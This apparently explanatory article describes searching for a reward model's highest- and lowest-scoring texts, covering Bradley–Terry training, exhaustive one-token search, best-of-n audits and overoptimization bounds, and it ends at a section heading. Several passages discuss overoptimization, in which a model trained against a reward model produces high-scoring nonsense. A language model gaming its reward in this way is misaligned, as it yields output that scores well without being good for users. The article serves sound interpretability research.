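# Highest- and Lowest-Scoring Texts as Evidence of What a Reward Model Has Learned

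## Reward models and the idea of reading them through extreme texts

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. Companies that build chatbots use reward models as a stand-in for human judgment. People compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which ones they will pick. Its scores then guide the training of a language model on far more text than anyone could read. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT.

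A reward model is trained to predict people's choices, without a written definition of a good answer. It learns whatever patterns help, and some of them have little to do with quality. For instance, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that reward models tend to favor longer answers even after developers balance the data for length. One way to find out what a particular model has learned is to search for its extreme texts, the answers it scores highest and lowest, and read them.

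### Training on pairs of answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those contractors' preferences 72% of the time, and the preferences of contractors left out of the training 70% of the time. Because the preferences are noisy, a reward model can predict them about as well as people agree with one another and still be wrong about many individual answers.

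The network usually starts as a language model, which reads text as a series of tokens (words, word fragments or symbols) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Developers replace the layer that produces those probabilities with a small one that computes a single number from the network's internal state at the last token of the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this the most common design. Other designs include process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning.

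To turn scores into predictions about choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

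Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the choices people made. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people would pick A 73 times in 100. Add 10 to both scores, and they become 12 and 11. The difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 0.73. The loss does not change either, so nothing in the training fixes the constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The difference does have a meaning: a lead of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, a lead of 3 to odds of about 20 to 1. (Some reward models learn from numerical ratings instead of pairs, and their differences cannot be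 read as odds in this way.)

A raw score therefore means little without a comparison. When Christian and colleagues used ten public reward models to score the same one-token answers to one prompt, the average score ranged from about −30 in one model to about +17 in another. A score of −5 would be roughly seven standard deviations above the average in the first model, seven below it in the second, and close to the average in a third. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects, and warns against treating the score as an absolute measure of value.

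In practice, though, the constant can be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used reward models to pick the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. The average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The constants evidently held some information about which prompts had good answers, although pairwise training does not guarantee this. Someone searching for extreme texts can ignore the constant when ranking answers to a single prompt, but should be cautious about concluding anything from a top score of 9 on one prompt and 4 on another.

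### Feature visualization

Vision researchers faced a similar problem earlier. A network that recognizes objects contains thousands of internal units, each of which outputs a number called its activation, and nobody specified what each unit should respond to. Feature visualization means constructing an input that makes a chosen unit's activation as high as possible, to see what the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) is the best-known account of the method, though the core idea goes back to 2009.

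The search starts with an image of random noise. A computer calculates how changing each pixel slightly would affect the activation, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x, where x is the image, f(x) the activation and η the step size. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for most of the images they show. The target can be a single neuron, a whole layer, or the network's final score for a class such as "dog".

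Searching a collection of photographs for those that excite a unit most is simpler than optimizing an image, but optimization can separate what drives the unit from what merely tends to accompany it in photographs. An optimized image can also mislead. For one unit, it looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah and colleagues asked for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the images mostly shared the texture of fur. One of the photographs that excited the unit showed a spoon with a similar color and texture.

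An unconstrained search produces an image dominated by fine-grained noise, which resembles nothing in the training data but makes the unit respond strongly. Most of the skill lies in constraining the search, for example by penalizing fine-grained patterns, by requiring that the image still work after small shifts and rotations, or by using a second network that has learned what real images look like. This last option gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which parts reflect the network under study and which come from the second one. Visualizations made with these constraints have also been criticized. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), for example, found that networks process them largely along different paths from natural images.

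### The same search over text

Here, a reward model takes the place of the unit, and an answer takes the place of the image. For a given prompt x, the task is to find the text y that maximizes r(x, y) and the text that minimizes it. Christian and colleagues liken the results to the "superstimuli" of vision research.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had already applied the idea to reward learning for simulated agents in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, citing feature visualization as an inspiration. They constructed imaginary sequences of actions that a reward model scored very high or very low, and had a simulated user label them. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. Reward models trained on ordinary experience wrongly gave high scores to moving on past the goal. Constructing the highest-scoring behavior exposed such errors before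 any agent acted on them, and the new labels corrected the errors.

Their objective adds a term for how plausible the behavior is. For text, the general form is

maximize r(x, y) − λ · cost(y),

where the cost is high for improbable text and λ sets how much that matters. To find the lowest-scoring text, one flips the sign of the reward and leaves the cost as it is, since the aim is still something readable. The usual cost is the negative log probability of the text under a reference model, a language model whose ordinary output serves as the standard of what is likely.

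λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the score. Suppose a plain answer scores 2 with a penalty of 10, and a bizarre one scores 5 with a penalty of 40. With λ at zero, the bizarre answer wins. At λ = 0.1 the two tie at 1 point each, and above that the plain answer wins. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, found the same tradeoff when searching for 12-token prompts that a language model would continue with "dog". Their most fluent prompt was a passable sentence fragment about animals, but "dog" was not the most likely next word. The prompt that favored "dog" most strongly was a jumble of words and code, more than 200 times as surprising per token as measured by the model used to score fluency.

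This objective is closely related to the one developers use in RLHF, where they train a language model to earn high scores while staying near the reference model. The RLHF objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far the trained model's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the exact solution, in which the ideal trained model assigns each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r(x, y)/β). (A constant added to every score for one prompt cancels here too.) The logarithm of the ideal model's probability, multiplied by β, is r(x, y) minus β times the cost, up to a constant. So when λ equals β, the highest-scoring text under the search objective is the single most probable answer of a language model trained perfectly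 against that reward model. λ can therefore be interpreted as the weight on KL divergence in training, not just as a matter of taste. Real training only approximates this ideal, though, and even the ideal model may rarely produce its most probable answer.

Thompson and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance and ran eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. In the experiments of Reddy and colleagues, the best setting depended on the task. A car-racing game worked best with the strictest restraint, and recognizing handwritten digits worked best with a moderate one. The task with the trap worked best with no restraint, as they had designed it to. The methods for finding extreme texts differ mainly in which texts they search and how strongly they enforce the cost, whether or not they include λ explicitly.

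### Where the analogy is loose

Feature visualization changes an image in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. These steps have no direct equivalent in text because tokens are discrete. Researchers have tried optimizing the continuous vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens, then rounding each result to the nearest real token. Thompson and colleagues point out that this rounding can lose much of the gain. Their method uses gradients only to shortlist promising replacements for a token, then tests actual texts.

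The score is also the network's output, whereas feature visualization mostly deals with hidden units. The nearest counterpart in vision is the final score for a class. The results are easier to interpret in one respect, because we know from the start that the score is supposed to predict what people prefer. The open question is where it fails to do so. Because the score is an output, some searches need nothing but scores. Other work examines the network's internals. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), for example, traces how a reward model's internal components contribute to the score.

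A reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring texts also depend on the prompt, whereas a unit in a vision network has one image, or one family of images, that activates it most. A superb answer to "What is the best thing ever?" may be a terrible answer to "What is the worst thing ever?", so any general claim about a reward model needs evidence from many prompts.

A reward model's lowest-scoring texts are informative, as are its highest-scoring ones. Many vision units, by contrast, output zero for everything that fails to activate them, so their lowest outputs reveal little. A very low reward score marks an answer that training would push a language model away from, so an innocent text with a very low score is as informative as a bad text with a very high one. Differences among the top scores matter more for what the trained model will write, however. The model's probabilities depend on e^(r/β),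 so an answer scored far below the rest becomes very unlikely, and how far below hardly matters.

The largest difference from the vision case is that developers go on to train other models to raise the reward model's score. That training could lead a model to produce nonsense text that scores highly, and the only obstacle is the text's low probability under the reference model. InstructGPT's developers added a KL penalty for this reason, to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after true quality begins to fall. High-scoring nonsense text may therefore deserve a second look, even though a vision researcher would discard a noise image that strongly activates a vision unit.

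There are four main ways to run the search.

| Way to search | Access it needs | What holds back improbable text | Is the result readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every very short answer | Scores and the list of tokens | Nothing except the length limit | Partly: real words mixed with fragments and code |
| Sample many answers, keep the best and worst | Scores and a language model to sample from | The language model writes every candidate | Yes, as a rule |
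| Search token by token | Usually the reward model's gradients; for guided decoding, scores and a language model's token probabilities | A fluency penalty (the cost term) or the language model's own probabilities | Often gibberish without such a restraint, much better with one |
| Train a generator to seek extreme scores | Scores for many attempts and a language model to train | A KL penalty during training | Usually, while the penalty is strong enough |

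## Scoring every one-token answer

The simplest search drops the cost term and limits the length of the answer instead. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, and a computer can score every one of them as an answer to a given prompt. Christian and colleagues introduced this exhaustive search for reward models in 2025, drawing loosely on a blog post by the programmer Bruce Dawson. Dawson pointed out that a common computer format for numbers has only four billion values, few enough to test a mathematical function on all of them.

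### From prompt to ranking

The prompt has to invite a one-word answer, and the possible answers have to differ clearly in value. Christian and colleagues used "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each token, a computer builds a short conversation in which a user asks the question and an assistant replies with only that token. The reward model then scores the conversation. Sample code for one of the models in the study, *GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, follows the same steps for a longer answer. Finally, the computer sorts the tokens by score. The highest-scoring token is the optimal token for that prompt, and the lowest-scoring is the pessimal token.

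Gemma, Google's family of open language models, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000. Both vocabularies contain English words and word fragments, pieces of words in many other languages and alphabets, bits of computer code, emoji, blank spaces of different lengths, and control tokens that mark things like the end of a text. Many words appear several times, with and without a capital letter or a leading space.

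Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impractical beyond one token. Gemma's vocabulary allows more than 65 billion two-token answers. At a thousand answers a second, a computer would need about four minutes to score all the one-token answers and about two years to score all the two-token ones.

Christian and colleagues took their ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard that tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Nine were in the top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The largest had 27 billion. Five developers made the ten models, starting from Gemma 2 for four of them and from models in the Llama 3 family for the other six.

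An ordinary language model gives a probability for every possible first token in a single pass, which takes less computation than scoring each token with a reward model. But its probability for "The" covers every answer that begins with "The", whereas a reward model scores "The" as the complete answer. Because many answers begin with such words, "The" and "A" were at the top of many lists when Christian and colleagues ranked first tokens by probability in Gemma models. In the largest chat version of Gemma 2, the fragments "Sub" and "Emp" ranked close behind "Love" and "Happiness", presumably because they begin words like "Subjective" and "Empathy".

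### Two models from one developer

Christian and colleagues give the most detailed results for two small models from the same developer and series. Both have similar scores on RewardBench.

| | 2B Gemma model | 3B Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 88.4 | 90.9 |
| RewardBench safety score | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| Optimal token | "LOVE" (4.56) | "freedom" (3.36) |
| Others near the top | "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE", "bliss" | "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination", "Opportunity" |
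| Near the bottom | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs | Mostly code fragments, such as ".startswith" |
| Lowest score | −9.63 | −11.43 (".assertFalse") |

Christian and colleagues think the Llama model's top words suggest a more individualistic and active picture of human value, and the Gemma model's a more emotional and interdependent one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes the two models as trained on the same preference data and traces such differences to the language models they started from. The data may not match exactly, because the Hugging Face card for what appears to be the Llama model's first training stage lists a different mixture of preference data from the Gemma card.

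The top scores are very close together, however. The Llama model scores "freedom" 0.11 points above "LOVE". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that people would pick "freedom" about 53 times in 100, which suggests at most a slight preference for individualism. Capitalization makes a much larger difference, as the same model scores "LOVE" almost a full point above "love", for a predicted 72 choices in 100.

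Small differences in score can mean even less. Christian and colleagues note that the Gemma model ranks "miraculous" above "miracle", although only the noun is a grammatical answer, and take this as a sign that emotional content outweighs grammar. But the gap is 0.016 points, which predicts that "miraculous" would be chosen over "miracle" 50.4 times in 100. Scores near the bottom of the Llama model's list come in steps of about 0.06, apparently because of rounding. Seven code fragments tie at −10.75, and the order within such a group is meaningless.

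The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The word is so obscure that its high score surprised Christian and colleagues. But "sonder" also means "special" in German compound words, and Gemma's vocabulary covers many languages. A score for one token out of context cannot show which meaning matters, if either does.

Eight of the ten models give their highest score to some form of "love", seven of them to a form in capitals. The 3B Llama model's top answer is "freedom", and that of a Llama model from the developer Skywork is "LIFE". Odder answers appear a little further down. An 8B Llama model from the same developer as the pair in the table has an end-of-text marker in second place and the programming term "InterruptedException" in its top twenty.

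The bottoms of the lists vary more. Sexual violence, terrorism and slurs recur, but one of Skywork's models has "cigarettes", "Venezuela" and "Syria" among its lowest twenty tokens, and a model from RLHFlow has both "Democrats" and "Republicans". The highest-ranked model in the study, second on the whole leaderboard, has "semesters" and "airlines" among its lowest, though neither word is harmful.

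Christian and colleagues suggest that harmful words at the bottom of the Gemma model's list reflect training for harmlessness, and that code at the bottom of the Llama model's list reflects training for helpfulness. The two models' safety scores in the table are almost identical, which gives some reason to doubt this. Their vocabularies also differ. Code fragments make up 16 of the Llama model's 20 lowest tokens, but many of them, including ".assertFalse", are not single tokens in Gemma, so the Gemma model could not score them as single tokens. When Christian and colleagues kept only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, code made up eight of the Llama model's bottom 20, alongside words for violence. The Gemma model's bottom 20 still contained no code, so some of the contrast is real, though the full lists exaggerate it.

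### The top and bottom of the scale

Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it also shows how the scores are distributed. For all ten models, most tokens score low and a few score far above the rest. In the 2B Gemma model, "LOVE" is about seven standard deviations above the average for the shared tokens, while the lowest score is only about three below it. In the 3B Llama model, "freedom" is about six above and ".assertFalse" about three below. Skewness, which measures lopsidedness and is zero for a symmetrical distribution, ranges from a barely noticeable 0.07 to 1.76 across the models.

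Much of this is expected. Very few of the 256,000 tokens are sensible answers to the question, so any competent scorer would separate those few from the rest. Christian and colleagues add that it may be appropriate to distinguish finely among the top-scoring tokens, since the top scores matter most in training.

Their analysis of sentiment is more informative because it compares meaningful words with one another. They used two lists of words that experts had rated as positive or negative. One list, AFINN-111, gives each word a number from −5 to 5. If a reward model distinguished equally well among good words and among bad ones, its score would rise at the same rate on both sides of zero. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the score rose faster among positive words in eight of the ten models, which means those models separated wonderful things from nice ones more sharply than terrible things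 from unpleasant ones.

Christian and colleagues then changed one word of the prompt. Asking for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest" gave very similar scores in every model, and positive words again had the steeper slope in nine of the ten. Asking for the "worst" thing reversed the pattern on average, making scores more sensitive to differences among negative words. But only five of the ten models showed this reversal clearly, so it is a weaker finding than the original asymmetry.

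They compare it with an effect in human choice that Shafir, Simonson and Tversky described in 1993. Suppose one holiday has striking attractions and equally striking drawbacks, and another is unremarkable in every way. People tend to pick the striking holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The wording of the question determines whether they attend more to the good features or the bad ones.

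If reward models work similarly, Christian and colleagues argue, the usual practice of asking raters which answer is better may leave a reward model less able to tell bad answers apart, which is a problem if the goal is to prevent harmful answers. They did not train any models to check this. The Bradley–Terry loss alone cannot cause the effect, because choosing the better of two answers and rejecting the worse one produce the same data point. The effect would have to come from raters judging differently when asked which answer is worse. Preference data may also contain few comparisons between two terrible answers, which would leave a reward model little to learn from about such answers, whichever question the raters were asked.

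### Answers to "best" and answers to "worst"

When Christian and colleagues plotted each token's "best thing" score against its "worst thing" score, the points formed a funnel. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, others did well on one and badly on the other, and a few did well on both. The "worst thing" ranking is therefore not just the "best thing" ranking reversed.

A simple model helps to separate these groups. Suppose each token's score has two parts, g for how acceptable it is as an answer to either question, and v for how good or bad the thing it names is. Then

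r(best) = g + v and r(worst) = g − v.

Adding the two scores gives 2g, and subtracting them gives 2v. The arbitrary constant for each prompt doesn't change how the tokens rank on either measure. Real scores will not separate this exactly, but Christian and colleagues ranked the tokens by the sum and by the difference, and the two lists look very different.

Most of the answers with the highest sums are noncommittal, like "Depends", "subjective", "Impossible" and "debated". These are reasonable replies to either question, and it is easy to see why raters would like them. The top twenty for the 8B Llama model mentioned above also include "recursion", "Belgium" and "Denise", which are harder to explain.

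The differences in score between two opposite prompts come much closer to a scale of values than the ranking for a single prompt does, so they are a better guide to what a reward model treats as good or bad. At one end are words like "joy", "happiness", "kindness" and "love", along with "pizza" and "kittens" in some models. At the other are "war", "cancer", "cruelty" and "genocide". Code no longer appears at the bottom, because ".assertFalse" is no better an answer to one question than to the other.

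This comparison also helps interpret the study's most troubling result, which is that terms for groups of people score very low, even on the "greatest thing" prompt. The word "homosexuals" has the second-lowest score in the 3B Llama model's entire vocabulary, and terms for Black people are near the bottom for the 2B Gemma model. Nearly every token in the vocabulary is an odd answer to the question, and some are only fragments of words, so oddness alone doesn't explain why these terms score about three standard deviations below the average token.

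Terms for groups should score low on the "worst thing" prompt, because naming a group there would be an insult. They therefore have some of the lowest sums. In the 2B Gemma model they make up most of the bottom twenty, including "Germans" and "Whites" as well as "Jews", "Africans" and "Palestinians". None of the ten models has such a term among its twenty lowest differences. The Gemma model, at least, seems to strongly penalize any mention of groups, more than it rates particular groups as bad things.

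That could still do harm, because a language model trained on these scores might learn to avoid mentioning gay people or Jews even when the subject calls for it, which Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure. Their explanation is that terms for groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so a reward model learns to treat the term itself as a bad sign. Earlier researchers found that software for detecting hate speech similarly flagged harmless sentences containing words like "Muslim" or "mosque". The explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture, because Christian and colleagues did not count how often the terms occur in chosen and rejected answers, or retrain a model on altered data. They acknowledge that poor documentation of the training data makes it hard to trace any behavior to its cause.

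### Agreement between models and the effect of common words

Christian and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how far two models agree. It is the share of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. For the one-token answers, every pair of models had a positive correlation, but the strength varied considerably.

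Models agreed more when they shared a base model or developer, were similar in size, or were close together on RewardBench. When Christian and colleagues put all four factors into one regression, the other three had almost no influence beyond that of closeness on the leaderboard. The best-fitting combination used leaderboard position and base model and explained 80% of the variation in agreement, with leaderboard position having by far the larger coefficient. The effect of base model was weak in this analysis, and the ten models form only 45 pairs, many of which have a model in common.

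Common words also tend to score higher than rare ones. Christian and colleagues compare this with the "mere-exposure effect" in psychology, in which people come to like things they have seen often. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, so the researchers repeated the analysis while holding sentiment constant. The table shows how many of the ten models scored more frequent words significantly higher.

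| Prompt asks for | Frequency alone | With sentiment held constant |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues stress that the effect survives the adjustment and is stronger for the "worst thing" prompt. For the "best thing" prompt, it nearly vanishes. Sentiment probably explains much of the original effect on positive prompts, but the adjusted analysis includes only words with a sentiment rating, so the smaller sample may also have contributed to the drop. The "worst thing" result is harder to attribute to sentiment, because a general preference for positive words should work against it. Christian and colleagues suspect that the base model's estimates of which words are likely have carried over into the reward model. If so, training would reward common words twice, through the score and through the KL penalty,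 which already favors likely text. They leave open how the score and the penalty interact.

### Comparison with human rankings

To check whether the rankings match what people value, Christian and colleagues compared them with data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors a pair of things, people or concepts from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks which they rank higher. The site combines the votes into a single ranking with the Elo rating system used in chess. The data covered about 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items by 12,515 users.

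The items average about two words, so this was not a one-token search. They include "Freedom of the press" and "Sliced bread". The reward models scored each item as an answer to a new prompt, "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

The average correlation between a model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. The average between two models was 0.55. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.29 means that a model and the humans put about 65 in 100 pairs in the same order, and 0.55 means that two models do so for about 78, compared with 50 by chance. The models therefore agree with each other more than with the site's users, but their rankings still differ considerably. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one, and "Gödel, Escher, Bach", a book about minds and mathematics, in another.

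Agreement with people was better at the top of the scale here too. The correlation was 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest, where models and people put about 54 pairs in 100 in the same order. The site's users ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. Both correlations are bound to be lower than the overall figure of 0.29, because putting 100 similar items in order is harder than telling the top of a list from the bottom, so it makes sense to compare them only with each other. That comparison assumes that the human ranking is equally reliable at both ends. Some items had very few votes ("Evolution" was in 3,195 comparisons and "Penile injury" in six), and if unpopular items tended to have fewer, noise in the human data would lower the bottom figure.

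The largest disagreements concern particular subjects. The site's users ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Christian and colleagues think this and similar cases show that the models systematically undervalue nature and life, perhaps because they learned about value from text alone. But 320th out of 7,530 is still in the top 5%, and other gaps are harder to dismiss. "Human sexual activity" falls from 45th among users to 5,913th among the models, and "Black people" from about 203rd to 6,591st. Terms for groups can therefore score low even when they are longer than one token and aren't being compared with code and word fragments.

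The website's visitors chose to vote, so they are not a representative sample of any population. Christian and colleagues had no information about individual users, who had no incentive to answer truthfully. The visitors also saw pictures. They were asked "Which do you rank higher?" and could judge by usefulness, importance or personal taste, whereas the models had to name the greatest thing ever. The correlation of 0.29 reflects all these differences as well as any failure by the models to capture human values. The site is more useful for finding large, specific disagreements than for grading the models overall.

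### The value of an exhaustive search

Scoring every one-token answer is certain to find the one that scores highest under that reward model, without requiring a starting point or a choice of how to sample. The complete ranking also supports negative claims. If a word is missing from the top hundred, it is not because the search overlooked it. None of the methods that handle longer answers can guarantee that they have overlooked nothing.

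People seldom want one-word answers from a chatbot, and reward models see few of them in training. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* notes that developers usually train reward models only on complete texts, and *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* argues that such models are not suited to scoring partial ones. The search presents the word fragment "Sub" as a finished reply, but no rater is likely to have judged anything like it. Scores for whole words that answer the question are more trustworthy than scores for fragments and code, which make up much of the bottom of some lists.

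The results also depend on the prompt. Replacing "greatest" with "best" changes little, and in a 2026 follow-up Christian and colleagues found consistent differences between Gemma and Llama models across 54 prompts, but all of these prompts were questions about value with one-word answers. Most tasks people give a chatbot, such as finding a bug or explaining a diagnosis, need longer answers, so a search over single tokens cannot show what a reward model favors in those tasks.

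Even for a suitable prompt, the best one-token answer may score far below the best short answer. Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based search on the 2B Gemma model and found a three-token answer to the "greatest thing" prompt that scored 9.4, nearly five points more than "LOVE". The answer was "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it.

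## Sampling many answers and keeping the best and worst

There are far too many possible longer answers to score one by one, but a language model can write a manageable number of plausible ones. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. Worst-of-n keeps the lowest-scoring answer instead. Developers use best-of-n to improve a chatbot's answers without retraining it. Examining a reward model with either method requires only its scores, and all the answers found are text that a language model wrote.

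### Running the audit

An audit starts with a set of prompts and a reference model to write the answers. For each prompt, the auditor draws n answers, sorts them by score, and keeps the best, the worst and a few picked at random from the rest. The random group shows what is normal for the reference model. If 40 of 50 top answers contain a bulleted list, that is little evidence that the reward model favors lists when 38 of 50 random answers contain one too. It also helps to shuffle the answers together and hide their scores before anyone reads them, since readers tend to find what they expect.

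Some known biases are worth counting in the answers from the start. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five strong reward models had persistent problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), and a bias toward the style of particular language models.

For tasks with known right answers, the comparison with the random group can be a single number. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) takes the share of correct answers among the top-scoring answers and subtracts the share among all answers. If the result is negative, picking top-scoring answers yields fewer correct ones than picking at random.

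A larger n lets the audit reach further into the extremes. At n = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of the reference model's answers. Gui and colleagues show that the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect on the winners until n is around 1/δ. To see the top 0.1%, an auditor therefore needs about 1,000 answers per prompt, or 100,000 for 100 prompts.

One large pool also serves for every smaller n. In a pool of K answers ranked from lowest to highest, the answer with rank j wins a random draw of n with probability

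C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. From 1,000 answers, an auditor can estimate how common a feature is among the best of 10, the best of 100 and so on, and see whether it grows as selection gets stronger. The pool supports no conclusion about an n larger than itself.

Temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens, also affects the mix of answers. At a temperature of 1, the usual choice in this research, answers appear as often as the language model's probabilities imply. A lower temperature produces many near-copies, so 1,000 draws may contain far fewer distinct answers. A higher temperature produces more broken text, which is likely to fill the lowest-scoring group and hide anything subtler there.

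The hardest choice is the reference model, because it determines which features of an answer vary and which occur together. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model to write either good answers that mention "AI" or worse answers that don't. They had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the rankings. As n, the number of answers sampled, rose from 1 to 16, the share of highest-scoring answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 20% to 60%.

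The share also rose when Hahm and colleagues used outside reward models that had no preference for the word "AI". Those models gave higher scores to better answers, which happened to mention "AI". The rise disappeared when the researchers made the answers with and without the word equally good. An auditor reading only the top answers would have wrongly attributed a habit of the reference model to the outside reward models. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect feature is a cleaner test, and it can give a different result from sampling answers.

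The best reference model depends on the question. To predict what training will amplify, it makes sense to sample from the model that developers are about to train, since its tendencies will affect the result anyway. To learn about the reward model itself, it is safer to sample from several unrelated models and trust the patterns that appear in all of them.

### Why the winners stay close to ordinary text

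An answer can only win if the reference model writes it in one of the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's ordinary probability. Best-of-1,000 therefore cannot make any text more than 1,000 times as likely as it was before. The KL divergence between the winners and the reference model's ordinary output has a limit as well:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. Over a 200-token answer, 5.9 nats averages about 0.03 nats per token, which is a very small shift.

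The formula follows from giving each answer a percentile u, the share of the reference model's answers that score below it. For a single sampled answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so selection multiplies the probability of answers at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. The calculation for worst-of-n is the same with the percentiles reversed.

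Researchers used this expression for years as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, which doubles its probability, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

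The derivation above assumes that percentiles are spread evenly, which is false when a single answer has a large share of the probability. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For n = 1,000, if no answer has a probability above one in 100 million, the formula is off by less than 0.02 nats. The formula is nearly exact for long, varied answers, but can be far too high for a factual question that the model nearly always answers in the same words.

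### How much of a high score is quality

As a simple model, suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 respectively. The standard deviation of the score is then √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 should score about 3.6 points above the average.

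*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the rule for dividing this lead between quality and error. Quality accounts for the same share of the lead as it does of the variance in scores, which here is 1/1.25, or 80%. About 2.9 of the 3.6 points are therefore quality and 0.7 are error. By the same rule, the lowest-scoring answer's quality is about 2.9 points below average.

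| n | KL bound (nats) | Winner's score above average | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 answers takes ten times as much computation and adds only 0.7 points. Other methods could not do much better without moving further from ordinary text. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that when scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average gain cannot exceed the standard deviation times √(2·KL), whatever the method. At a KL of 5.9 nats, the limit in this example is 3.8 points, and best-of-1,000 already achieves 3.6.

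In this model, quality keeps rising with n, and error never accounts for more than 20% of the top score on average. The highest-scoring answers are therefore very good, which makes the reward model's flaws hard to spot by reading them. Answers that score 3.6 have an average quality of 2.9, but the quality of any one of them could easily be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.8. Because of this variation, an oddity in a single top-scoring answer is weak evidence of a flaw, but it is worth investigating if it recurs across 30 prompts.

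### When errors are heavy-tailed

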